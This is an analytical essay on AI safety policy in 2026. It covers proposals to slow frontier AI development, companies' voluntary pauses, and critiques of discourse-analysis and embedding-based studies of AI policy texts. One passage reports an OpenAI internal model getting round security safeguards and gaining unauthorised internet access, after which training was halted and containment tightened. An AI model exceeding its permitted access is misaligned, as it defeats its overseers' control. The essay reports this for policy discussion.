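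Public confidence is a reason for companies to have their models checked, but not to slow down, since a company could pass every audit while developing AI as fast as it can. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei is more favorable and credits the Accord with recommending steps similar to embedded evaluators. The White House was also considering whether to make the framework binding, which would matter more than the companies' promises.

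The same day, Trump signed an order that renames AI "super intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). The new name could confuse debate over the bill to ban superintelligence that Sanders and Casar had introduced six days earlier, because the bill uses the term in a much narrower sense.

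### Five principles for a law

In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress to act and outlines a law with five principles. Anthropic has taken voluntary steps that roughly match them. He still opposes stopping or pausing AI, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

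| Principle | What it would mean | What Anthropic has done |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally | Published risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or third parties check models and safety practices | Agreed to an assessment by METR |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside the company with employee-like access | Started working with them |
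| A speed limit | Companies wait before using a new model to improve future ones | Adopted a 14-day wait |
| Pacing the frontier | Progress slows enough for safety work to keep up | Delayed training its next model |

The speed limit is the newest idea. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amodei suggests companies wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, which the article presents as a sign of pressure from investors. Anthropic calls this wait an experiment and may extend it.

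A simple model shows how much the length matters. Suppose it would take 120 days to develop the next model with the current one's help, and a newly trained model doubles the speed of research. If researchers use the new model at once, they finish in 60 days. If they first have to work for *w* days with the old one, the total is

*w* + (120 − *w*)/2 = 60 + *w*/2

| Wait | Time to the next model | Increase |
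|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | – |
| 14 days | 67 days | 12% |
| 60 days | 90 days | 50% |
| 90 days | 105 days | 75% |

A 14-day wait therefore has little effect at this speed, but it matters more as research gets faster. If the work took only 30 days with the old model and 15 with the new one, a 14-day wait would raise the total from 15 days to 22. With a 60-day wait, researchers would finish the work with the old model before they could use the new one. The rule could be useful against runaway acceleration, which Amodei says he wants to prevent. Under Anthropic's voluntary version, the company decides whether a model "advances the frontier" and has to wait.

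Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal bill should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. Under the proposal, companies that obeyed the new law would still have to pay for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but criticises much else in Amodei's essay.

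The four texts answer the five questions as follows. The Accord sets out remedies more clearly than fears, so its first two answers are inferred from those remedies.

| | Employees' statement | Amodei, September | Amodei, November | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | AI outruns people's ability to understand or control it | The same, plus massive cyberattacks and an authoritarian lead | Loss of control, misuse, and authoritarian states building AI first | Frontier AI that does not work as intended |
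| Cause | Automated research and competition | Self-improving AI, misaligned agents and a commercial race | Careless choices by developers and weak rules | Too few checks inside companies |
| Protected | Society at large | Humanity and the American lead | Humanity and the democracies | The public |
| Restriction and trigger | None yet, only tools for pacing | Limits on the rate of progress, by agreement | Checks and a waiting period for each new frontier model | None, only audits and controls |
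| End | Nothing to end | No stated condition | No stated condition | Companies can withdraw |

### What the companies did

Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely is looser than a written commitment, because it depends on what the company's leaders believe and includes no test that outsiders could apply.

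In November, however, Anthropic made some real sacrifices. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that it postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It planned to use the time to improve the next model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which makes it fully precautionary.

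Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the 42 days Anthropic gave up. Both can be right, since Amodei was describing the setback to Anthropic and the forecasters the effect on the world. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, and its rivals did not stop. The day before the essay appeared, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the recent gains of its Gemini models.

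OpenAI paused for a different reason, after an internal model got round its security safeguards in September and gained unauthorised internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reports halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

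OpenAI paused in response to a failure of control and resumed after 11 days with better containment. The alignment problem remained unsolved, and OpenAI did not need to claim otherwise. The aim of Anthropic's delay is harder to check. The company will extend the delay if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory in January, but it has not said what would count as satisfactory. This leaves Anthropic free to wait longer than it planned or to resume when waiting becomes expensive.

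OpenAI's leaders have also moved towards the control rationale. On the day Amodei published his second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that AI development must preserve "humanity's control over its own future". Lotz reports that they proposed shared safety standards and revisable limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Such limits could still make sense after researchers had solved alignment, whereas Amodei's argument for pacing mostly concerns the time needed to solve it.

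### Who should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to Amodei being the one to call for a slowdown. Anthropic was winning the race at the time and was preparing to sell shares to the public with talk of a $30 trillion market. Karpf's shorter piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), observes that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not enough to delay the share sale, which took place in November.

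That month the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that went further and called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the center's *AISN #86* (2026).

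Anthropic defends its place in the race by arguing that responsible practices spread. Amodei says that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in adopting it. He calls this a "race to the top", and concedes that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic speeds up the race to superintelligence in order to spread practices that are still inadequate. The argument supports encouraging companies to copy good practices, but a company in second place can do that too, so it is a much weaker reason to build the most capable model.

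Anthropic has also argued that pausing alone would achieve little. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes a newsletter passage in which the company says a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. The two-to-three-day estimate supports this argument and is also evidence against presenting the six-week delay as a serious brake on AI.

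The suspicion that companies gain from rules they shape is harder to settle. A general slowdown in new models would suit a company that already leads the market, and large companies can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than small ones. But a waiting period hurts the company with the best model most, because it cannot use that model for research. Amodei also rejects protection from lawsuits and freedom from stricter state laws, both of which an industry usually wants from federal regulation. This part of his proposal is good evidence that he isn't simply writing rules for Anthropic's benefit.

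Enforcement is the weakest part of the voluntary arrangements. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because a government can impose serious penalties, and METR can impose none. METR also depends on companies for access. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report on Hugging Face, although the investigators said it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They also admitted that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced their drafting decisions.

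METR met a similar limit at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used the company's internal data to estimate how much progress there had sped up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, and the reason fits both alignment and national security concerns. The redactions also mean the public has to trust METR's conclusion without seeing most of the best evidence for it.

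The companies' best reply is that they are asking for legislation. Amodei wants governments to require every frontier company to accept evaluators, and a statute could give those evaluators the right to publish and let a regulator impose fines. Until Congress passes one, a company could still promise to slow down if its main rivals did the same. It would lose nothing if they refused, and Carlsmith's example suggests that such a promise could work between rivals who all fear the race. Competition law often forbids companies from agreeing to limit what they produce, which is presumably one of the legal difficulties Amodei has in mind when he says coordination will need government support. A government that wanted slower development could remove that obstacle without setting the pace itself.

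## Studies that read policy texts closely

Amodei's essays appeal to alignment, control and national security within a few pages, and readers have to judge which of these reasons his proposals depend on. Researchers who study policy texts have the same problem. Many of them use discourse analysis, a family of methods for studying how wording makes some policies look necessary and others unreasonable. Their studies explain well how people argue about restricting AI, but are less reliable on how common an argument is or why somebody made it.

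### Coding a single sentence

A discourse analyst first chooses a set of texts, called the corpus. She then codes them by labeling passages with terms such as "adversary" or "regulation". Some labels come from a theory and others from a first reading. Finally, she infers what the wording makes seem necessary or legitimate, and which options it leaves out.

Suppose a minister says, "To keep our families safe from dangerous AI, we must build it before our rivals do."

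| Words | Code | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| "To keep our families safe" | Protection | Opponents seem careless about families |
| "from dangerous AI" | Harmful technology | Limits on AI seem reasonable |
| "we must" | Necessity | There seems to be no choice |
| "build it before our rivals do" | Adversary, race | Speed and secrecy seem justified |

A close reading shows that the rivals determine the policy, because the minister calls AI dangerous and then proposes to build it. A word count would miss this, since she mentions safety and rivals once each. She also ignores the options of making an agreement with the rivals and of having nobody build AI.

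The inference is the weakest part because the minister may sincerely believe that her rivals are careless and that whoever builds AI first will decide how safe it is. Safety would then be her real reason, and the sentence does not rule this out.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Many analysts of AI policy start from securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998. The theory describes how a speaker with authority presents something as a threat to the survival of something people value, and asks an audience to accept measures outside normal politics. For example, a minister might present a rival with powerful AI as such a threat, and ask parliament and voters to accept a secret programme exempt from safety law.

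Securitisation theory requires the audience to accept the claim of a threat, whether or not the threat is real, so a speech alone is only an attempt at securitisation. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could cause human extinction. Within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", according to Fortune (2026). Cruz accepted the fear, but that does not mean he accepted an exceptional measure against the risk.

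Speakers can also claim to protect all of humanity, which scholars call macrosecuritisation. MIRI's draft treaty is a clear example, since it would allow members to bomb data centres for everyone's protection.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) distinguishes threats from risks. A threat is a direct danger to survival, often from a named enemy, and people use it to justify exceptional measures such as secrecy. A risk is a condition that could lead to harm, and it justifies precautions such as safety margins. Both framings differ from normal politics, where people trade one benefit against another.

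### Adversaries and risks in American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for these patterns in 25 American "speech acts", their term for public texts by government bodies, technical experts and the press. They counted how often each of 30 codes appeared and which ones appeared together.

In the threat pattern, passages about security also mention adversaries and military uses, while in the risk pattern, passages about risk also mention regulation and monitoring. Two official documents show the contrast: a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

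| Share of each document's codings | Commission | Biden's order |
|---|---|---|
| Militarisation | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

Militarisation appears about three times as often as regulation in the commission's report, which mentions China 696 times. In Biden's order, regulation appears about 13 times as often as militarisation.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that security bodies write about enemies because that is their job. They also consider whether threat language was typical of Donald Trump's first term and risk language of Biden's, but call this explanation inconclusive, partly because a 2020 order by Trump was closer to the risk pattern. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations, because the commission's report dates from 2019, when Trump was president.

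Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect threat language and risk language to lead to different policies. Threat language encourages governments to militarise AI, spend more on the race and take less care, and in an extreme case to strike a rival's data centres first. Risk language leads to rules like the one in Biden's order that required developers of large models to report their training and test results. Drug companies and aircraft makers already follow similar rules. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer the risk approach, though they warn that it can make people feel permanently insecure. In the long run, they would like governments to handle AI through normal politics.

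They also describe cases where measures taken out of national fears protect everyone. If the United States makes companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies, the weights will also be harder for terrorists to steal. States gave up biological weapons programmes for national security reasons before they negotiated a treaty against such weapons. National security concerns therefore work against international restraint mainly when officials fear the rival more than the technology.

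The choice of texts is the study's main weakness. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells searched government websites for documents that discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. Their corpus can therefore show how officials write about AI as a security issue, but not how often they do. One of the documents is a congressional report called *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, so it is to be expected that 43.7% of its codings concern militarisation. The study also did not trace what happened after each text appeared, so its claims about expected policy effects come from theory and examples.

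### Do visions of the future narrow policy?

Other researchers start from the future a text describes. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, uses the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for shared visions of a future that people hope to reach through science and technology. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) apply the idea to three groups in *The Stories We Govern By*, using one manifesto to represent each. MIRI's *The Problem* represents people who fear extinction. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents scholars concerned with present harms such as discrimination.

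They did not count codes. They put the same questions to each manifesto on four dimensions.

| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Extinction, unless governments step in | Abundance through growth | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
| Social order | Laboratories endanger everyone | Builders bring progress and regulators obstruct it | Communities share power over research |
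| Science and technology | May escape human direction | Can solve any material problem | Political, and sometimes better not built |
| Who can change course | Governments acting together | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Organised communities |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that those who fear extinction, accelerationists and critical scholars all treat the future as fixed unless people adopt their own remedy, and that this narrows the policies anyone considers. Those who fear extinction push for central control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critical scholars come to see reform as futile.

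The point about narrowing is fair, since someone who accepts MIRI's choice between a global off switch and extinction will have little interest in better compensation for victims of AI. But Oldenburg and Papyshev call all three visions "deterministic", which is too strong. Anyone who gives a warning predicts what will happen if people do nothing, and gives it because they think people can act.

They also find determinism in the EU's AI Act, because it sorts risks in advance, and in the compute threshold in Biden's order. By that standard, almost every precautionary rule is deterministic. They would rather have governments collect evidence of actual harm, run pilot schemes and improve redress. This would work well for hiring tools, where regulators can learn from mistakes. They acknowledge but do not answer the objection that a catastrophe might allow no second attempt.

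Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how the ideas in these manifestos reach policymakers, and suggest that later researchers interview the people involved. A single text is also a poor guide to the views of a group, or even of one organisation. MIRI, for example, gave American security officials other reasons to want an off switch. Bakiner's study, which Oldenburg and Papyshev cite, is better evidence of how groups differ because it covers 302 responses to the draft AI Act.

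### What companies mean by safety

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, examined 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each site for seven words, including "safety", "trust" and "accountability", and finished collecting documents in July 2025. Two of the researchers developed the codes and tested them on small batches, and one then coded the whole set.

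De and colleagues found that the companies divide responsibility for safety among themselves, users, governments and civil society, but rarely make clear who would be accountable for actual harm. The companies compare AI to nuclear power and aviation, which suggests that it is dangerous but experts can manage it. They also describe safety as work that never ends, which the researchers think leaves room to excuse failures. The companies welcome some regulation but want it to be narrow, or "surgical", as Anthropic puts it.

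The distinction between responsibility and accountability helps judge control. A company can accept a duty to be careful without giving outsiders the power to stop a project.

De and colleagues are less convincing when they infer a strategy from the wording. In one document, Google says that some uses of AI could change society so much that it would be undemocratic to let companies alone set the standards. De and colleagues interpret this as a way for Google to strengthen its authority over everything else. They may be right, but if opposing and supporting regulation both count as ways of keeping power, no statement could count against their interpretation. They could test it by coding safety documents from governments and campaign groups the same way. If those were equally vague about accountability, the vagueness would reveal little about companies in particular.

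### How extinction scenarios entered policy

Government documents on the risks of AI used to leave out societal collapse. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) cites an American document from 2016 and a European Commission one from 2021 as examples. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe later events, starting with the pause letter of March 2023. Soon after the letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the warning to the European Parliament that September. The center then helped draft SB 1047 in California, and in 2024 Yoshua Bengio became chair of a working group on the EU's Code of Practice.

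This history is only the introduction to a review of academic papers. Bareis and colleagues found 188 papers on AI and existential risk, kept 81, and had at least two reviewers read each one. Many of the papers put dates or probabilities on a catastrophe, while almost none discussed the chips, money and institutions that AI depends on. This criticism of the papers is reasonable, but it does not explain what persuaded policymakers. The review also left out blogs, books and commentaries, which Bareis and colleagues acknowledge dominate the debate.

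Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies promoted the fear of extinction to distract politicians from discrimination and deepfakes. He points out that none of the executives who called for a pause in 2023 paused, and that von der Leyen praised the industry's voluntary rules seconds after repeating the warning about extinction. This fits his theory, but also a simpler one, that the executives were worried but did not want to stop alone.

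AI companies did not invent the fear of AI. *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, a first-hand timeline, describes a growing community of people worried about AI in 2012, three years before OpenAI existed. Money from outside the companies also helped the fear spread. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) reports that several well-funded groups had recently appeared there. Most had links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats preventing an AI catastrophe as a priority. Companies could still use a sincere fear for their own ends.

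Boine, in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, gives a more specific account of how the fear reached the AI Act. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the draft Act had no category for a system with so many uses, and there was little evidence of the harm such systems might do. Safety researchers had been following companies like OpenAI for years. Most believed that models become more capable, and so more dangerous, as developers use more computing power. In Boine's account, legislators needed an answer quickly and these researchers had one ready. They proposed a compute threshold, and legislators adopted one.

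Boine argues that the rest of the Act came from a different story, about biased algorithms that make decisions about people's lives. Some harms fit neither story. Companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, need little computing power and are not used for decisions such as hiring, so they may escape the strictest rules. Yet a 14-year-old boy killed himself after a chatbot he had become attached to encouraged him to do so.

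Her other case is about competition between the United States and China. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, called AlphaGo's victories at Go China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Boine describes how American writers and officials adopted the comparison and came to see the competition as a new Cold War, in which export controls seemed natural and cooperation seemed naive.

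Boine argues from selected cases without coding a corpus, and her evidence is stronger for the United States than for China. The National Security Commission's 2021 report says the Go victory "shocked other nations into action". For China, she relies on Lee's opinion and on the government publishing its AI plan two months after AlphaGo's second famous match, though a national plan probably takes longer than that to write. Boine also notes that many countries were publishing AI strategies at the time, and that China's did not mention the United States.

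### Small samples and disagreements between coders

Most of these researchers picked their texts by hand, and that choice can determine the result in advance. Jakaria (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation*, chose 44 documents to balance optimistic, critical and regulatory views. He then found that they presented AI in three ways: as an opportunity, a risk and an object of control. The study can describe those views in detail, but it can't show that they are the main ones. A random sample, or every text of one kind from a given period, would be better evidence, and computers make it practical to analyse that many texts.

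Coders may also disagree about a text. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the Center for AI Safety's statement as threat-based because it mentions extinction. But the statement uses the word "risk", names no enemy and asks for no exceptional measure, so another coder could reasonably put it in the other group. Researchers disagree more about Marc Andreessen. Oldenburg and Papyshev treat him as a leading opponent of people who fear extinction, while Bareis and colleagues write that his ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring that fear into American policymaking. His manifesto strongly supports the first view.

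Researchers can measure such disagreement by having two people code the same passages separately. Simple percentages are misleading, because coders sometimes agree by luck. Suppose each of two coders labels 80 of 100 passages "risk" and 20 "threat", and they agree on 80 passages. If they had applied the labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

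of the passages. A common measure called Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

Perfect agreement would score 1, so 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report no agreement figure, and neither do De and colleagues, though they describe how they refined their codes.

Some teams talk through their disagreements instead. *Education-centered critical policy analysis of AI* (2026), a study of Ghana's national AI strategy, used weekly meetings over about six weeks to compare codes and refine definitions. Discussion catches careless mistakes, but unless the team records its initial codes, readers can't tell how much the result depended on coders persuading each other. Even a high kappa shows only that the coders applied the labels consistently, and the labels themselves may still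 be poor.

### From the wording to the motive

Officials often give the reason that the law requires. The Bureau of Industry and Security would probably cite national security for its chip rules whatever its officials' motives, because its authority to issue them depends on that justification. The AI Act begins with the internal market for a similar reason. A researcher who coded Article 1 at face value might conclude that legislators cared more about trade than about rights.

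Policy texts can also be a poor guide to what governments will do. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), which compares AI strategies from 13 African countries and the African Union, warns that governments often promise more in such documents than they can soon carry out.

Interviews with participants can fill some of these gaps. The Bletchley Declaration reads as a single agreed position, but *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, the Blavatnik School of Government's account of the summit, describes a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" between three analyses of the problem. Interviews could reveal which countries held which view, and what each accepted in return for its signature. However, people forget, and they prefer to remember reasons that reflect well on them.

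Drafting records are harder to revise afterwards. Dated drafts, amendments and minutes can show who proposed a phrase, what it replaced and who objected. They could show whether legislators took the AI Act's phrase about "alignment with human intent" from the Bletchley Declaration. They could also test Oldenburg and Papyshev's claim that fear of extinction narrowed the Act. If it did, other options that appear in drafts from before safety researchers gave their advice should be missing from later ones. Interviewers could then ask the people who removed those options why.

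## Studies that measure policy texts by computer

Interviews and drafting records can explain where one law came from, but there are too many AI bills to study each one this way. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) found 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions that American legislators introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. Researchers can compare that many texts if a computer first turns the words into numbers. This method is good for finding bills that share a subject or a sentence, but much worse for explaining why a bill restricts AI.

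### Counting distinctive words

The simplest method, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), builds on work that the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones published in 1972. It gives a word a high score if one document uses it often and few others use it at all:

score = *tf* × ln(*N* / *df*)

Here *tf* is the number of times the word occurs in the document, *N* is the number of documents, and *df* is the number of documents that contain the word. Suppose one of 100 laws uses "system" and "discrimination" five times each. If all 100 laws contain "system", its score in that law is 5 × ln(1) = 0. If only ten contain "discrimination", its score is 5 × ln(10), or about 11.5.

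*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, a study led by Paulo Carvão of Harvard, used TF-IDF to find words that set one group of policies apart from the rest. Safety policies stood out for "risk", "vulnerability" and "incident", and national security policies for "export", "circuit" and "control". The method's main weakness is that it doesn't distinguish between different meanings of a word. In the national security policies, "control" mostly refers to export controls, but the method would count it the same way in a demand for human control over AI.

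### Finding topics

A topic model looks for words that tend to occur in the same documents. The best-known kind, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. The expected share of word *w* in document *d* is a sum over all the topics *k*:

*P*(*w* | *d*) = Σ *P*(*w* | *k*) × *P*(*k* | *d*)

Suppose a bill is 70% about hiring and 30% about deepfakes. If "bias" makes up 2% of the words in the hiring topic and 0.1% in the deepfake topic, it should make up 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 0.1% = 1.43% of the bill. The computer starts with the actual word counts and estimates the topics that would best explain them. It does not name the topics, so researchers label each one based on its most typical words.

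Pham and colleagues sorted their bills into 12 topics, which they merged by hand into seven clusters. The largest were synthetic content and generative AI, with 542 bills, and AI task forces, with 531. None of the seven is about catastrophes or loss of control. A Vermont bill on safety standards for "inherently dangerous" AI appears under consumer protection, next to a New York bill called the digital fairness act. A topic model can hide a rationale that few bills share by placing those bills in a larger group with similar vocabulary.

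### Comparing meanings

An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model produces for a passage. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, even if they have no words in common. Researchers treat each list as an arrow and measure how closely two arrows point in the same direction, using cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 12 + 12 = 24. Drawn as arrows, the lists each have a length of 5, so their similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

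To score a bill against a rationale, researchers define the rationale and compare the definition with each passage. They then combine the comparisons into one score, and how they do this can decide the result. For example, a bill might have two passages. One requires employers to check hiring software for bias. The other forbids them to buy such software from a hostile state, which could use applicants' personal data to recruit spies.

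| | Rights | National security |
|---|---|---|
| Passage on bias | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Passage on hostile states | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Average of the two | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Highest score only | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Researchers who average the passage scores would classify this as a rights bill, but those who keep only the highest score would classify it as a national security bill. Adding eight more passages like the first would raise the average for rights to 0.68 and lower the average for national security to 0.35. The highest scores would not change, so researchers using them would still classify the bill as a national security bill because of one passage in ten.

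### Scoring 91 policies

Carvão and colleagues used the highest-score method on 91 policies, mostly American laws, bills and executive orders. They scored each policy in five categories: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each category has a rubric of six or seven weighted items, 31 in all. For example, testing requirements count for 25% of the safety score and whistleblower protection for 10%.

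The researchers interviewed 24 experts for about half an hour each to check the categories and items. They found the experts through their own contacts and referrals, and most were based in the United States. The experts considered the weights too abstract to criticise as numbers, so the weights rest largely on the researchers' judgement. For instance, incident reporting was not prominent in the safety policies, but the researchers gave it a weight of 15% because experts strongly supported it.

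The computer split the policies into 1,854 overlapping passages of 200 words, about 20 per policy. For each item, it kept only the policy's most similar passage, and the study reports that similarity on a scale of 0 to 100. A policy's safety score therefore depends on at most seven passages, however long the policy is.

Most policies scored well in several categories. According to the study's text, the 20 policies the researchers chose as examples of safety averaged 54.7 on national security and 53.3 on safety. The EU AI Act scored 61.41 on safety and 52.89 on national security. Carvão and colleagues conclude that AI laws pursue several aims at once and that public debate is wrong to sort them into separate categories.

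They also asked six commercial language models to score five of the policies using the rubrics. The models usually gave most of the score to one or two categories. Here are the results for Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination.

| | Embedding method | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil and human rights | 67.45 | 65.75 | 87.5 | 81.25 |
| Safety and security | 60.69 | 45 | 50 | 37.5 |
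| National security | 56.69 | 1 | 3.75 | 0 |
| Antitrust | 53.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Industrial policy | 51.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The study calls this flattening, because the commercial models miss secondary aims that the embedding method detects. But the two sets of scores use different scales. In the prompt, 0 meant "not addressed" and 50 meant moderate, explicit coverage, whereas a cosine similarity of 0.50 doesn't indicate moderate coverage. The prompt also included at most 35,000 characters of each policy, or very roughly 5,500 words, so the models probably received only the opening recitals of a long EU law.

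### Is the overlap real?

The Colorado scores are good evidence that much of the overlap is not real. Colorado's law is against discrimination, so the commercial models' score of zero for antitrust was reasonable. The embedding method gave it 53.83, higher than the 50.31 for the EU's Digital Markets Act, which is meant to stop large platforms from abusing their power. Colorado's law also scored 56.69 on national security, slightly higher than the 56.56 for the Biden administration's rule on exporting AI chips and model weights.

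One explanation is that embeddings compress the scale. English-language legal texts resemble one another in many ways, so even unrelated ones rarely score near zero. The Sherman Act, an American competition law from 1890, scored 40.71 on national security, so a score of about 40 can mean that a text has nothing to do with a category. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that compression probably explains part of the pattern, but they still treat the lack of very low scores as a finding about how legislators write.

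The highest-score method adds to the problem because a long law is more likely than a short one to contain a passage that resembles a given item.

The rubrics also overlap by design. Protecting critical infrastructure and defending against cyberattacks make up 35% of the national security rubric, and cybersecurity makes up 15% of the safety rubric, so a single passage about hackers can raise both scores. Secure computers do serve both aims, but it would be misleading to treat the resulting link between the scores as a discovery about the laws. Removing the cybersecurity items from both rubrics and scoring the policies again would show how much the overlap matters.

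The choice of policies explains why the safety group scored higher on national security than on safety. Seven of the 20 are excerpts from the White House's AI Action Plan, on subjects such as secure data centres and biosecurity. In the study's full table of scores, these seven average 56.1 on national security and 47.9 on safety. The other 13 average 53.8 on national security and 55.2 on safety, so without the excerpts the group scores higher on safety.

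The method records that a topic is present but not what the text does about it. For example, the passage that excludes national security from the EU AI Act would resemble a definition of national security. With the highest-score method, an exemption can therefore raise a law's score for the subject it exempts. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that they do not distinguish between promoting, restricting and exempting something.

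Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. The AI Act scores 58.08 on safety and 51.58 on national security in the table, but 61.41 and 52.89 in the text. Applying the rubric's weights to the Act's seven item scores gives 58.08, so the table is probably right. California's SB 53 appears in the table twice, once as a safety policy that scores 55.28 on safety and once as an industrial policy that scores 43.87. The researchers may have used different versions of the bill. They published their data and code, so others can look for the cause.

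The biggest gap for the four rationales is in the rubrics. None of the 31 items covers alignment, and the phrase "alignment testing" appears only in a long list of synonyms for safety tests. Human oversight, which is close to the control rationale, counts for 15% of the safety score. The rubrics address who holds power only as market concentration under antitrust. MIRI's draft treaty could score well for its inspections and limits on chip exports, but the reason for the treaty would barely affect its score.

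### Testing the method on AGORA

Carvão and colleagues then applied their method to 883 more documents from AGORA, a collection of AI laws, regulations and standards kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They put each document in its highest-scoring category and did the same with scores from two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. All three methods put broadly similar numbers of documents in the antitrust, rights and industrial policy categories. They differed mainly in which documents they classed as safety and which as national security.

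This is weaker support than it appears, because two methods could each label 100 documents "industrial policy" without labeling the same 100. The researchers compared some results with AGORA's existing subject tags, but they did not report how often the method agreed with human readers.

AGORA leaves out most general laws that affect AI without mentioning it, such as those on negligence or discrimination. It also includes bills that never passed, and most of its documents come from the US federal government. Researchers can use it to study what American officials and legislators have written about AI, but not to compare how strictly different countries govern it.

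### Language models as coders

A language model can also do the job of a human coder, marking which definitions from a list apply to a document. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses classifications that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced for 684 federal documents in AGORA, dated from January 2020 to January 2026. The model marked whether each document mentioned any of 24 risks, and whether it described clear measures against them, usually in at least a paragraph.

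Several of the 24 risks roughly match the four rationales.

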